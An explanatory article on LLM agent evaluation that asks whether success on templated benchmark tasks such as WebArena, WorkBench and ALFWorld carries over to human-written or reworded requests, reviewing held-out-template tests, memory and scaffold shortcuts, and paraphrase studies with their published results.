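# Do LLM agents' success rates on templated tasks carry over to human-written tasks?

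## Templated tasks, human-written tasks and the question between them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. An LLM agent is an LLM that can also take actions, such as searching a database, clicking a button on a web page, sending an email or running code, and use the results to choose its next step. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent completed each one. Many benchmarks are less varied than their size suggests, because their builders wrote a few dozen or a few hundred sentence patterns with gaps and filled the gaps with different names, dates and products to make several hundred tasks. An agent that scores well on such a benchmark may be able to do the kind of work the tasks describe, or it may merely fit the patterns. The difference matters to anyone who uses benchmark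 scores to predict how an agent will handle requests that people write for themselves.

### Agents, graders and success rates

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The scaffold includes the prompts that tell the model what its job is, the tools it may call, and the code that carries out its choices and returns the results. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that testing an agent always tests the model and scaffold together.

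Small changes to the scaffold can change a score noticeably. In *WorkBench*, Styles, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 on office tasks. The agent's most frequent error was not following the required output format, for instance by leaving out a keyword that the scaffold needed before it would carry out an action. They had the scaffold repeat the task, up to five times, whenever the keyword did not appear properly, and accuracy rose from 43% to 49% with the same model. In *WebArena*, a benchmark of tasks on websites, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) deleted the instruction to stop if a task looked impossible, and their GPT-4 agent's score rose from 11.70% to 14.41%.

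The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent succeeded. For tasks that involve action, a good grader checks the state of things after the agent has finished. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent reports a successful booking, and the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable graders, but they can reject a correct answer that arrives in an unexpected form. Models handle free-form answers better, though their verdicts can vary from run to run. Builders calibrate model graders against human judgement, which is slow and expensive.

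A success rate is the share of attempts that the grader passes. Agents vary from run to run, so each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another. A benchmark's headline figure is an average of these rates, usually with equal weight for every task, so templates with more tasks have more influence on it. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of agents on aircraft emergency procedures, has 73 tasks from 12 scenario templates, and one template supplies 12 of the tasks. The model GLM-5.1 leads GLM-5.2 by 7.3 percentage points when every task has equal weight, but trails by 1.4 points when every template does, because much of its lead comes from that one large template. The overall order of the 12 models changes little, so the choice of weights matters mainly for close comparisons.

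### How one template becomes many tasks

WebArena consists of working copies of familiar kinds of website: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and an administration panel for the shop, with a map and an encyclopedia as aids. Zhou and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves under three rules. A task had to need more than one or two actions. It had to be creative, so a common errand such as opening an account needed an extra constraint. The writer also had to turn the task's wording into a template by replacing some of the words with slots. For example, "Create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one" became "create a {site 1} account identical to my {site 2} one". The writer then listed values for the slots, such as Reddit and GitLab. Each task made by filling the slots is an instance of the template.

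This procedure yielded 241 templates and 812 tasks, or about 3.3 tasks per template. Tasks from the same template closely resemble each other. For example, a copy of the task list on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, has these three near the top: "What is the top-1 best-selling product in 2022", "What is the top-1 best-selling brand in Quarter 1 2022" and "What are the top-3 best-selling product in Jan 2023". The last one has "product" where it should have "products", the kind of error that comes from filling slots in a template.

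WorkBench is more regular. Styles and colleagues wrote 69 templates and made exactly ten tasks from each, for a total of 690. The tasks take place in a simulated office with five databases (calendar, email, website analytics, customer records and a project board) and 26 tools for reading and changing them. Each template has three wordings, which are counted together as one of the 69. In one template, the first wording is "Cancel all future meetings with {name}". The second gives a reason first: "{name} is leaving the company. Can you cancel all future meetings with them?" The third begins "I need to cancel all future meetings with {name}" and ends with a polite request.

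Every WorkBench template has a function that takes the task's slot values and computes what the databases should contain after the task is done. If the task is to cancel the next meeting with Carlos, the function returns a calendar without that meeting, and the grader compares it with the calendar the agent left. The agent can take any steps, including mistakes it later corrects, as long as the databases match at the end.

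Templates are appealing largely because of that function. Once it exists, an eleventh task needs little more than another name, which is why Styles and colleagues describe their method as scalable and suggest extending it to fields such as accounting. Templates saved WebArena's builders less work. They had to think up only 241 templates instead of 812 separate tasks, but they still had to supply reference answers question by question, with two annotators for each and another to settle disagreements, and three of the builders wrote the programs that check the remaining tasks.

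Templates can also produce fresh instances, so an agent that has memorised the right answer for Carlos must still look up the calendar for Nadia. They also make it easy to identify related tasks when analysing results. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026), a study of unwanted side effects, ran 11 models on 201 tasks from 47 templates. It estimated the uncertainty in its results by resampling whole templates, rather than individual tasks, 10,000 times. This is sensible because results on tasks from the same template tend to be similar, so they carry less information than results on the same number of independent tasks.

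The drawback of templates is that they fix much of each task in advance. The wording outside the slots stays the same unless the builders supply rephrasings. Two of Styles and colleagues' sample tasks, both about reminding people to attend an event, differ only in the date. The structure of the goal also stays the same. One long WorkBench task asks for a meeting if page views fell by more than 10% in the past week and a reassuring email otherwise, and new values would not change that choice between two actions. The structure also determines the kinds of tool the agent needs.

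A template only partly fixes a task's difficulty. WorkBench's calendar search returns at most five events, so cancelling all meetings with someone takes one search if there are three meetings but several if there are a dozen. The GPT-4 agent sometimes cancelled the first batch and stopped. A conditional task may also need no action, as in 122 of WorkBench's 690 tasks. Zhou and colleagues give the example of forking a code project, which means making one's own copy of it. "Fork metaseq" and "Fork all repos from Facebook" come from the same template, but the second requires repeating the job many times.

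Some benchmarks generate many more tasks from each pattern. ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, has six task types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) used it with 3,553 training tasks and 274 test tasks, an average of more than 600 per type. The variety comes from 120 rooms and the movable objects in them.

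### Who writes what

People wrote the templates for both WebArena and WorkBench, although WebArena's writers could use ChatGPT for inspiration. A templated task comes from a pattern that someone writes once and fills in many times, whereas someone writes each human-written task individually, with its own goal and wording. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that Anthropic describes, counts as human-written because its tasks are problem reports from real software projects on GitHub. Its grader runs each project's own tests. Anthropic advises developers to use similar sources, starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures in their bug tracker and support queue.

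Published labels often blur the distinction. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, call the 381 WebArena tasks in their test set "human-authored". People did write the templates, but a reader could easily think they wrote 381 separate requests. Kim and colleagues say that WebArena has 241 "intents", a word that Zhou and colleagues also use for the individual instructions. A comparison table in the original WebArena paper lists "Diverse Human Tasks" as a feature of the benchmark, which refers to tasks that people meet in daily life and not to how the tasks were written. The number of templates, where a paper gives it, is a better guide to how the tasks were written than these labels are.

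Lù and Reddy used their label to contrast WebArena with a third kind of task, those generated by a language model. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro explore WebArena's sites while playing 250 invented people and write 3,000 tasks, called A3-Synth, to train a smaller model. Model-generated tasks can be templated too. In instructions adapted from WebArena's own guidelines, Lù and Reddy told the model to write patterns with variables, such as "Browse the {section_name} section to find a post containing {topic}".

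Model-generated tasks would be a much cheaper substitute for human-written ones, but their difficulty is hard to control. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tested five leading agents on writing tasks that a given model would solve between 12.5% and 75% of the time. Depending on the agent, only 14.6% to 25.0% of the tasks landed in that range. If a model does worse on a generated set than on a templated one, the generated tasks may just be harder, so the result is weak evidence about how the model would do on requests from people.

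### What can differ between two sets

Suppose that an agent succeeds on 70% of a set of templated tasks and on 55% of a set of human-written ones. The gap, which is the templated rate minus the human-written rate, is 15 percentage points. The two sets may differ in at least five ways, each of which could produce a gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that the agent has learned little beyond the templates.

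The most obvious difference is wording. Instead of "Cancel all future meetings with Carlos", a manager might write "Carlos finishes on Friday, can you tidy up my diary?" If she only wants the meetings removed, both requests require the same change to the calendar, but hers doesn't mention meetings or cancelling.

Her goal may also differ. She may want a colleague to take over some of the meetings, which the cancellation template cannot express. Even when the goal is the same, the difficulty can change, because Carlos may have three meetings or thirty, and a short request may leave the agent to work out what "tidy up" covers.

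WorkBench and WebArena also differ in their interfaces. A WorkBench agent calls functions, whereas a WebArena agent clicks and types in a browser. An agent may work better with one interface than the other, so a gap between its success rates on the two benchmarks could come from the interface rather than from whether the tasks are human-written.

Grading can also differ between the two kinds of task, because human-written tasks seldom come with a function that computes the right result, and their builders may use a model as judge instead. Lù and Reddy list the grader, along with complexity and scale, among the differences between A3-Synth and WebArena. The judge's instructions can also affect the results. When Lù and Reddy withheld the hints that described what success should look like, the judging model's verdict changed on 21.3% of the attempts it judged again.

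Only some of these differences involve overfitting. Template-specific overfitting is success that depends on features of a benchmark's templates and disappears when those features change, even though the required skill stays the same. An agent that scores lower because the human-written tasks are longer has not overfitted, and people would probably find those tasks harder too. If the grader rejects good work, the agent has not failed the task. But an agent has overfitted if it can clear Carlos from the calendar when the request follows the template, but not when the same request is clearly worded in another way.

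The scaffold may also be at fault. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) describes a pilot in which software recognised repeated requests by comparing them with stored text patterns. Every held-out request passed, 14 out of 14 on an easy set and 18 out of 18 on a harder one. But the stored patterns contained phrases copied almost word for word from the training sentences, and the held-out requests reused those sentences with new values, so the test could not show whether the software would recognise other wording. The paper predicts that the method will cover far fewer natural requests than the 100% figures suggest, though this prediction is based on how the patterns work and was not measured.

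A small gap between the two success rates doesn't rule out overfitting either. If the human-written tasks happen to be easier, that can hide a real loss from overfitting, and the two rates may be equal.

Whether success on templated tasks carries over to human-written ones matters more as scores rise. The best agent that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks. By April 2026, Lù and Reddy could cite systems scoring above 70% on public leaderboards. If success rates differ between templated and human-written tasks, judging whether such a rise carries over requires knowing which of wording, goal, difficulty, interface and grader accounts for the gap, and whether any of it is overfitting.

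## How agents overfit to templates, and what held-out templates reveal

An agent can overfit to templates through its model, its scaffold or a memory that it fills as it works. In each case, what the agent or its developers learned from one instance of a template helps with other instances, but may not help when the template changes. Testers can detect this overfitting only if they include tasks that the earlier learning did not cover.

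### Training on the test's own templates

Training a model on a set of tasks makes the actions that worked on them more likely, but it does not separate the features of a request that make an action right from those that merely accompany it. Suppose a model trains on a hundred instances of "Cancel all future meetings with {name}", where the right first step is always to search the calendar for the name. The model may learn how to clear a person from a calendar, or only that this string of words calls for that search. Its result on the 101st instance will be the same either way. The difference appears when the request is worded differently, such as when a manager asks the agent to tidy up her diary now that Carlos is leaving.

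Agents can overfit this way whenever developers split a templated benchmark into training and test sets task by task. WebArena has only a few tasks per template, but if a random split puts most tasks in the training set, most test tasks will still share a template with a training task. In ALFWorld, a test task can share its template with hundreds of training tasks.

### Rules written for known tasks

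Developers can also build knowledge of the test tasks into the scaffold without training the model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, considered this a much more serious problem than test questions leaking into a model's training data, because developers can program the knowledge directly into the agent. Agent benchmarks typically have only a few hundred tasks, so a table of stored answers could in principle score 100% on many benchmarks.

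Kapoor and colleagues' main example is STeP, which at the time led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%, more than 10 percentage points ahead of the next agent. STeP's developers had written policies, or fixed procedures for particular jobs, to solve WebArena's tasks. For example, several tasks on the discussion forum involve a user's profile page, which STeP's policy reaches by adding "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. This saves the agent from having to find a link, but it stops working if the site changes its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues add that an agent may call such policies dozens of times in one task, so small risks build up. If each call worked 99% of the time, thirty calls would all succeed only about 74% of the time.

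Kapoor and colleagues did not accuse STeP's developers of cheating. The developers wanted reusable policies for a fixed set of tasks known in advance, and the design suits that purpose. But a company choosing an agent would be misled if it read 35.8% as a forecast for its own tasks. Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark builders responsible for preventing this, since designing one benchmark without shortcuts is much easier than inspecting every agent for them. They expected STeP's accuracy to be drastically lower on unfamiliar websites, but they did not measure it.

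Strictly speaking, the profile policy overfits to a website. It would help with any request that involves a profile on that forum, including one that a person writes from scratch, so exposing the overfitting would require a different forum, not just new templates on the same one. By contrast, a policy that carries out the whole task from one template could fail when someone asks for a different task on the same site.

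### Memories built from earlier instances

Some agents write such procedures for themselves. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, built an agent that starts with only a description of the basic actions and works through a website's tasks one at a time. When a language model judges that an attempt succeeded, the system extracts the reusable steps, or workflow, and adds them to the agent's memory for the next task. It also replaces specific details with general names, so that "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}". The result can look very much like the template that WebArena's builders used to make the task. When the agent gets another task made from that template, it already has the steps in memory.

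A user may want an agent to reuse a method that worked before, just as an office assistant who gets the same request every Monday should reuse last week's method. The benchmark score is misleading only if someone uses it to predict success on requests that do not recur.

The system in *ActionEngine* (2026) was designed more carefully to store general knowledge, but its test leaves the same question open. Zhong, Faisal and colleagues had software explore each website in advance and build a map of its page types and the operations available on each. With this map alone, their agent completed 73.1% of 655 WebArena tasks. They then generated one warm-up task from every WebArena template, without using the test tasks or their slot values, and let a repair program correct the map wherever an attempt exposed a fault. Success rose to 91.2%. Anthropic's agent Claude Code, using the same underlying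 model and no map, completed 82.7%, so ActionEngine's lead depends on the warm-up.

Zhong and colleagues describe general repairs. The program fixed menu controls that did not respond, added pauses for slow pages and noted how a site's search treats inexact matches. The researchers barred it from adding shortcuts for particular tasks. Such repairs could easily help with other requests on the same sites. But the warm-up had covered every template in the test, so the 18.1-point gain comes from pages and menus that the program had already had a chance to check for these same kinds of tasks. Repairing the map with half the templates and testing on the other half would show how much of the gain extends to new templates.

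*WebChallenger* (2026) resets its agent's memory after each task to its state at the end of exploration, so what the agent learns from one test task cannot help with the next.

### New values, new templates and new writers

The least demanding test keeps the templates and changes the slot values. It detects memorised answers and fixed sequences of actions, but not dependence on the wording or structure of the goal, because those stay the same.

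*DRIVE* (2026), a method for giving web agents reusable skills, deliberately uses a similar test. It groups the tasks on each WebArena site by type and assigns 30% to training and 70% to testing, with as many types as possible in both, so that the test is representative and a few common types don't dominate it. A good result suggests that an agent can handle new tasks of familiar types, but the test doesn't measure how it does on unfamiliar types.

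Testing on held-out templates is more demanding than testing on new goals from the training templates, and it can reveal that an agent depends on the wording and goals of the templates it trained on. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) reports results from both tests on WorkArena, a benchmark built on the business platform ServiceNow. It uses 24 templates for training and holds out 7 for testing. An agent that does well on new goals but badly on held-out templates may have overfitted, but the held-out templates may also just be harder or need a skill that the training never covered.

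A held-out template can also be too similar to the training templates. The 24 training templates include one for ordering an iPad mini, one for ordering an iPad Pro and three for ordering laptops. If the iPad Pro template had been in the test set instead, success on it would have shown little more than that the agent had learned the iPad mini task. Templates written by the same people may also share features, such as stating every detail or asking only for things that a program can check. An agent could depend on those features and still do well on every held-out template.

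Human-written tasks can differ from the templates in all of these ways, so they can reveal an agent's dependence on anything the templates have in common. They are less useful for explaining why success rates fall, because so much besides the template can change at once.

Holding out websites is a separate choice from holding out templates. Lù and Reddy tested their model on WebArena, whose sites it had trained on, and on ServiceNow, which no training task had used. The ServiceNow test could reveal a habit like STeP's profile shortcut, but the WebArena test would miss it.

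Kapoor and colleagues proposed that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its test tasks should differ from its training tasks. New problems of the same sort are enough to test an agent that only has to solve school arithmetic problems, but an agent meant to handle any task on the web should be tested on kinds of tasks it did not see in training. Of the 17 agent benchmarks they surveyed, eight were meant to cover any task within a domain, and only one of those eight had suitable held-out tasks or a stated plan to add them.

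### The same rule in a new template

Researchers on physical reasoning drew this distinction before LLM agents were common. In *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence*, Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2021) used a version of Angry Birds, a video game in which the player launches birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. They designed 75 templates by hand and sorted them into 15 scenarios. One physical rule, such as rolling a round object along a surface until it hits the target, solves all the templates in a scenario. Software then made 100 levels from each template by moving the objects and adding distractions.

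Xue and colleagues measured two kinds of generalisation. For local generalisation, they trained an agent on 80% of a template's levels and tested it on the rest. For broad generalisation, they trained it on some of a scenario's templates and tested it on the others, which involved the same physical rule. They warned that success at local generalisation might reflect a memorised trick rather than a grasp of the rule.

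The four learning agents in Phy-Q, which improved by trial and error, did much worse on new templates than on new levels from familiar templates. On new levels from familiar templates, the two agents that received a description of the objects passed about 33%, and the two that saw only screenshots passed about 24%. On new templates, all four passed between 9% and 14%. Phy-Q also tested three past champions of an Angry Birds competition for AI programs, which follow strategies that their developers wrote without having seen Phy-Q's levels. The champions passed about 15% of new levels from familiar templates, roughly half the learning agents' rate, but on new templates they passed almost twice as many levels as the learning agents. Since the champions did not do worse on new templates, the learning agents' drop is probably not due to harder levels.

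Keeping the rule fixed was Phy-Q's main advance over PHYRE, an earlier collection of physics puzzles that also tested agents within and across templates. Xue and colleagues pointed out that PHYRE's held-out templates might need physical rules that were absent from training, so a low score could mean that the agent never had a chance to learn the rule. Tests on WebArena have the same problem, because its templates are not grouped by the skill they need. The size of the drop in Phy-Q is weak evidence about LLM agents, which have broad knowledge from earlier training, but the design is a good model for testing them.

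### One task per template in WebArena

Wang and colleagues saw that their agent's memory might help mainly on tasks that repeat a template. To check, they grouped WebArena's tasks by template, picked one at random from each group and ran the agent on the resulting 197 tasks. Each task therefore came from a template not yet represented in the memory.

Agent Workflow Memory compares its agent with STeP and with two agents that have neither stored workflows nor site-specific policies. One, AutoEval, uses a model to judge its attempts and then refines them. The other, a plain agent, uses the same web-browsing framework and text version of each page as Agent Workflow Memory's agent.

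| Agent | All tasks | One task per template | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 35.5% | 33.2% | −2.3 |
| STeP | 33.0% | 32.1% | −0.9 |
| AutoEval | 20.2% | 23.2% | +3.0 |
| Plain agent | 15.0% | 20.5% | +5.5 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the workflows carry over to new templates, since their agent still had the highest success rate. The result supports that, because their agent did 12.7 points better than the plain agent here, and it should have done no better if its memory helped only with repeats. In one of their examples, the agent learned to find a place on the map by name, and later used those steps to start a longer workflow for finding a place's postcode.

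However, removing the repeated templates shrank the memory's advantage by about 8 points, from 20.5 points on all tasks. Some of that drop may be the lost benefit of having seen the same template before, and some may be chance, since a success rate measured on 197 tasks is typically off by about three points. The agent also had fewer tasks to learn from. On the map site, it had needed about 40 tasks to get the memory's full benefit, and the smaller set has only 24 to 51 tasks per site, so the agent did much of this test while its memory was still filling up.

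Whether a template is held out depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. STeP's developers had written its 14 workflows for WebArena before the test, so choosing one task per template did not hold out any templates from it. Its steady score of 32.1% is therefore not evidence that its workflows would work on new templates.

### Fifteen tasks from held-out templates

The more recent *MAG* benchmark (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between familiar and held-out templates for a model that had trained on WebArena tasks. In MAG, an agent works from screenshots to complete tasks on WebArena's sites, and writes a sentence of guidance for a human user at each step. Gan, Wei and colleagues used the 581 WebArena tasks for which they had a recording of an earlier agent succeeding, so the set leans towards tasks that agents can do. They assigned tasks individually, rather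 than by template, to a training set of 407 and a test set of 174. As a result, 159 of the test tasks share a template with at least one training task, and only 15 do not.

Gan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, in two stages. First, the model imitated recorded demonstrations, which taught it the output format but did not make it more successful. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted a task six times and training strengthened the steps from attempts that did better than the average of the six. The model often failed all six times, which left nothing to strengthen, so they added recorded successes by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 where they had them. After ten rounds, the model's success rate on the whole test set rose from 6.9% to 13.2%.

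| Model | 159 tasks from shared templates | 15 tasks from held-out templates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, without training on MAG | 36.5% | 7 solved |
| Open model before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 1 solved |
| Open model after reinforcement learning | 13.8% | 1 solved |

Reinforcement learning doubled the open model's successes on shared templates but added none on held-out ones, which looks like overfitting. GPT-5.5 did at least as well on the 15 held-out tasks as on the others, so they do not seem harder in general. Gan and colleagues suggest that training mostly improved performance within known templates, but they warn that 15 tasks are too few for firm conclusions.

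With only 15 held-out tasks, a trained model that has not overfitted could still do this badly by chance. Suppose its true success rate on held-out templates is also 13.8%. The chance that it fails all 15 tasks is 0.862¹⁵, or 10.8%, and the chance that it solves exactly one is 15 × 0.138 × 0.862¹⁴, or 25.9%. It would therefore solve at most one task about 37% of the time.

If none of the improvement carried over, the true rate is still 6.9% and the chance of exactly one success is 38%, compared with 26% if all of it carried over. The result favours overfitting, but only slightly, because a gain of 6.9 points on 15 tasks amounts to about one extra success. The calculation also treats the tasks as independent, so the evidence is even weaker if some of them share a held-out template.

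GPT-5.5 is also an imperfect check on difficulty, because the two models find different things hard. The trained model solved almost none of the tasks whose demonstrations took more than eight steps, whereas GPT-5.5 solved between 20% and 38% of them. If the 15 tasks include a larger share of long ones, the trained model would do worse on them for reasons unrelated to templates. Gan and colleagues could have avoided most of these problems by assigning whole templates to either training or testing, so that all 174 test tasks came from held-out templates.

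### Why success varies within a template

Agents often succeed on some instances of a template and fail on others, which benchmark builders cite as evidence that the instances are not just one task repeated. Zhou and colleagues looked at 61 WebArena templates and found that GPT-4 completed every instance of only four, while the older GPT-3.5 did not complete every instance of any template. In many cases a model completed just one instance. Styles and colleagues found that their GPT-4 agent's success rate was between 10% and 90% on most WorkBench templates. It was 0% or 100% on only 15 of the 69, which they took as a sign that the tasks within a template are diverse enough to evaluate agents.

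*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 templates for tasks in phone apps, such as creating a calendar event or sending a text message, and fills the slots at random for each run. An agent using GPT-4 Turbo scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% with three sets of random values. Rawles and colleagues then ran 20 trials of each task from a smaller group of templates, comparing runs that reused the same values with runs that drew new ones. The agent always failed at adding an expense and at editing a note when the values stayed the same, but succeeded fairly often at both when they changed.

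These results show that instances of a template can differ greatly in difficulty. A tester who had tried only the first set of values would have wrongly concluded that the agent could not add an expense. The results also suggest that one memorised sequence of actions probably could not complete every instance, so it is worth testing agents on new slot values.

Mixed results across a template's instances do not rule out overfitting, because the variation comes from the slot values and the data behind them, whereas overfitting concerns the parts of the template that stay fixed. Suppose an agent can clear someone's calendar only when the request begins "Cancel all future meetings with", and it stops too early when there are many meetings. It might pass six out of ten instances in the original wording and none in any other. An agent that understands every wording but also stops too early would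 pass the same six, so the original results would not distinguish the two agents.

The builders' agents were also unlikely to show this problem. They were general-purpose models, tested when the benchmarks were introduced, before anyone had trained on the templates or written policies for them. Their varied results cannot show how agents behave after two or three years of development on the same tasks.

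Some of the variation arises because a conditional WorkBench task may need no action with some slot values. Styles and colleagues found that the GPT-4 agent passed 75% of the tasks that needed no action and 36% of the rest. An agent that does nothing regardless of the slot values will pass the tasks that need no action and fail the others, so it gets a mixed success rate without understanding the request.

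The WorkBench results are evidence that an agent's success depends a good deal on the template. For 15 of the 69 templates, the agent either passed all ten instances or failed all ten. If it had independently had a 43% chance of success on every task, which was its overall rate, fewer than one such template would be expected. Allowing for different success rates in email, calendar and other kinds of work raises the expected number to only about one. This doesn't prove overfitting, because some jobs may simply be easy or hard for the agent. To find out whether an agent depends on the fixed part of a template, testers would have to change that part while keeping the values, goal and grader the same.

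## Keeping the task and changing the wording

A wording test changes only the phrasing of a request. The agent starts from the same room, website or database, and the same grader checks for the same end state. If the agent fails only on the new wording, the failure cannot be due to a longer task, a different interface or a stricter grader.

Researchers report the drop in success rate either in percentage points or as a share of the original rate. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% has dropped 20 percentage points, which is a relative drop of 25%. The relative drop is always at least as large as the drop in percentage points, so it matters which one a paper gives.

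The reworded instruction may leave out something the agent needs, or it may be harder for any reader to understand. Careful researchers therefore check that both wordings mean the same thing, and compare agents trained on the templates with agents that were not.

### People's own words for ALFWorld's goals

In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) introduced a household simulation of the same name and ran a test of this kind, before LLM agents were common. They trained an agent called BUTLER on goals from 12 templates, two for each of the six task types. They then gave it goals that crowd workers had written for ALFRED, the older benchmark of simulated robot tasks that ALFWorld takes its rooms and tasks from. For example, a template might produce "put a hot apple in fridge" for a task that a person might describe as "warm up apple to put in fridge".

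The crowd-sourced goals contain 66 verbs and 189 nouns that never occur in the training goals. The verbs include "chill", "grab" and "rinse", and the nouns include "rag", "lotion" and "vault". The nouns also include misspellings such as "baisin" and "cheair", which someone designing paraphrases would probably leave out.

People chose these words freely, but they were describing existing tasks, and every goal still belongs to one of the six types. Their descriptions are therefore human wordings of templated goals, not fully human-written tasks, which makes them well suited to testing the effect of wording.

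Three research groups used them over the next three years. The table gives success rates in rooms that appeared in training and in new rooms.

| Agent | Familiar rooms, templated | Familiar rooms, human wording | New rooms, templated | New rooms, human wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTLER, in the 3D simulation | 19% | 8% | 10% | 3% |
| GPT-2 agent, 42 demonstrations | 47% | 17% | 40% | 22% |
| The same agent after practice | 69% | 32% | 60% | 37% |
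| GPT-2 agent, 3,553 demonstrations | 91% | 42% | 95% | 57% |
| PET | 70% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 60% |

BUTLER learned by imitating a rule-based expert in a text version of the household, and then had to act in a 3D simulation, where it could misidentify objects or bump into furniture. Its only knowledge of language came from pretrained word representations and its training goals. Shridhar and colleagues were surprised by how many of the human-worded goals it completed.

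Later papers often quote a higher score for BUTLER, about 40% in familiar rooms, which comes from the text version. The 8% on human wording comes from the 3D simulation. The like-for-like fall is 11 points, whereas comparing these two scores gives 32.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, Micheli and Fleuret (2021) replaced BUTLER's specially built network with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained and tested it only in the text version. After training to reproduce the expert's actions in all 3,553 demonstrations, it achieved nearly all the templated goals, but its success rate was 49 points lower on human-worded goals in familiar rooms and 38 points lower in new ones.

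They also trained a version on only 42 demonstrations, then let it practise by attempting goals and learning from its own successes. Across the three versions, the gap in familiar rooms widened from 30 points to 37 to 49, but success on human wording rose from 17% to 32% to 42%. More training on templates therefore helped with requests in people's own words, but the gap widened because it helped more with the templates.

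PET, the system described in *Plan, Eliminate, and Track* (Wu, Min and colleagues, 2023), did much worse than the best GPT-2 agent on templates but somewhat better on human wording. A language model with 530 billion parameters first breaks the goal into steps, such as taking an apple, heating it and putting it in the fridge. A second model hides objects that seem irrelevant and checks whether each step is complete. A smaller network, trained on the expert's demonstrations, chooses the actions.

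With human wording, PET lost 25% of its success rate in familiar rooms and 11% in new ones, while the GPT-2 agent lost 54% and 40%. This difference is clearer than the one in their final scores, since PET's three-point lead on human wording in new rooms could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues attribute PET's smaller loss to its planner, which was given a few example plans in its prompt but was not trained on ALFWorld's goals. They noticed that the GPT-2 agent, when given a human-worded goal, often made one wrong move and then repeated it. PET may also have recovered more easily because it picks from a list of permitted actions, while the GPT-2 agent has to write its own.

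The planner's success with human wording depended on its size. With 2.7 billion parameters, it produced the reference steps for 99% of templated goals in familiar rooms but only 5% of human-worded ones. With 530 billion parameters, the rates were 99% and 40%. Part of that gap comes from strict matching, which marks "chill the mug" as wrong if the reference step is "cool the mug".

Some of the drop in success also comes from errors in the human-written goals. One crowd worker asked for a pencil to be moved to the other side of the desk, but the task requires putting it on a shelf, so an agent that followed the request would fail.

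### ALFWorld-Para

The agents in these early tests are far weaker than current ones. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) returns to ALFWorld with newer models and a more systematic set of rewordings called ALFWorld-Para. The set covers 226 goals in familiar rooms, each reworded in 29 ways, for 6,554 instructions. Each rewording replaces the original instruction when a task starts, while the game, the permitted actions and the condition for success stay the same.

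The 29 types come from two independent changes. The first changes how the request expresses the action, in one of nine ways. For example, "Put a book in sidetable" can become "set a book in the sidetable", "could you put a book in the sidetable?" or a hint such as "the sidetable is currently missing a book". The second changes the names of the objects, either by adding detail to the original word, as in "hardcover book", or by using a synonym, as in "put a novel in the end table". Nine changes to the action alone, two to the objects alone and 18 combinations make 29.

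Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the sentence frames and object names separately, a further check by a language model removed poor candidates, and software combined the rest. Three people compared 328 of the rewordings with the originals to check for changes in meaning. After settling disagreements, Kim, Song and colleagues judged that 97.3% described the same task. The exceptions all involved vocabulary, such as "love apple" for a tomato and "cackleberry" for an egg, which the researchers deliberately kept in the benchmark as rare but real synonyms.

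They tested five models guided only by a prompt, and agents trained on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning. The trained agents all started from the open model Qwen2.5, with either 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters, and differed in the training algorithm (PPO, GRPO, GiGPO or StraTA). The table below shows some of the results. Its last two columns group the rewordings by what happened to the object names, and leave out those that only added detail.

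| Agent | Original goals | All rewordings | Relative drop | Object names unchanged | Object synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 (24B), prompted | 80.7% | 63.8% | 20.9% | 76.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3 (14B), prompted | 82.1% | 60.1% | 26.8% | 77.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), before training | 24.2% | 15.3% | 36.8% | 22.5% | 4.4% |
| PPO (7B) | 86.0% | 49.8% | 42.1% | 73.5% | 10.6% |
| GRPO (7B) | 75.8% | 50.9% | 32.8% | 68.4% | 19.7% |
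| GiGPO (7B) | 95.8% | 61.8% | 35.5% | 89.2% | 12.1% |
| StraTA (7B) | 92.1% | 62.5% | 32.1% | 89.6% | 15.0% |
| PPO (1.5B) | 56.5% | 27.1% | 52.0% | 45.7% | 2.9% |
| GiGPO (1.5B) | 84.4% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 78.3% | 18.2% |
| StraTA (1.5B) | 91.6% | 53.2% | 41.9% | 84.4% | 7.0% |

Every model did worse on the reworded goals, with relative drops between 21% and 52%. GiGPO-7B had achieved nearly all of the original goals and led a prompted model twice its size by 13.7 points, but its lead fell to 1.7 points when the goals were reworded.

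Kim, Song and colleagues point out two reversals between training algorithms when the goals are reworded. PPO-7B beats GRPO-7B by 10.2 points on the original goals but trails it by 1.1 points on the rewordings. StraTA-1.5B also leads GiGPO-1.5B on the original goals but trails it by 0.6 points on the rewordings. Because the new leads are so small, it is safer to conclude that the old leads disappeared than that the order reversed.

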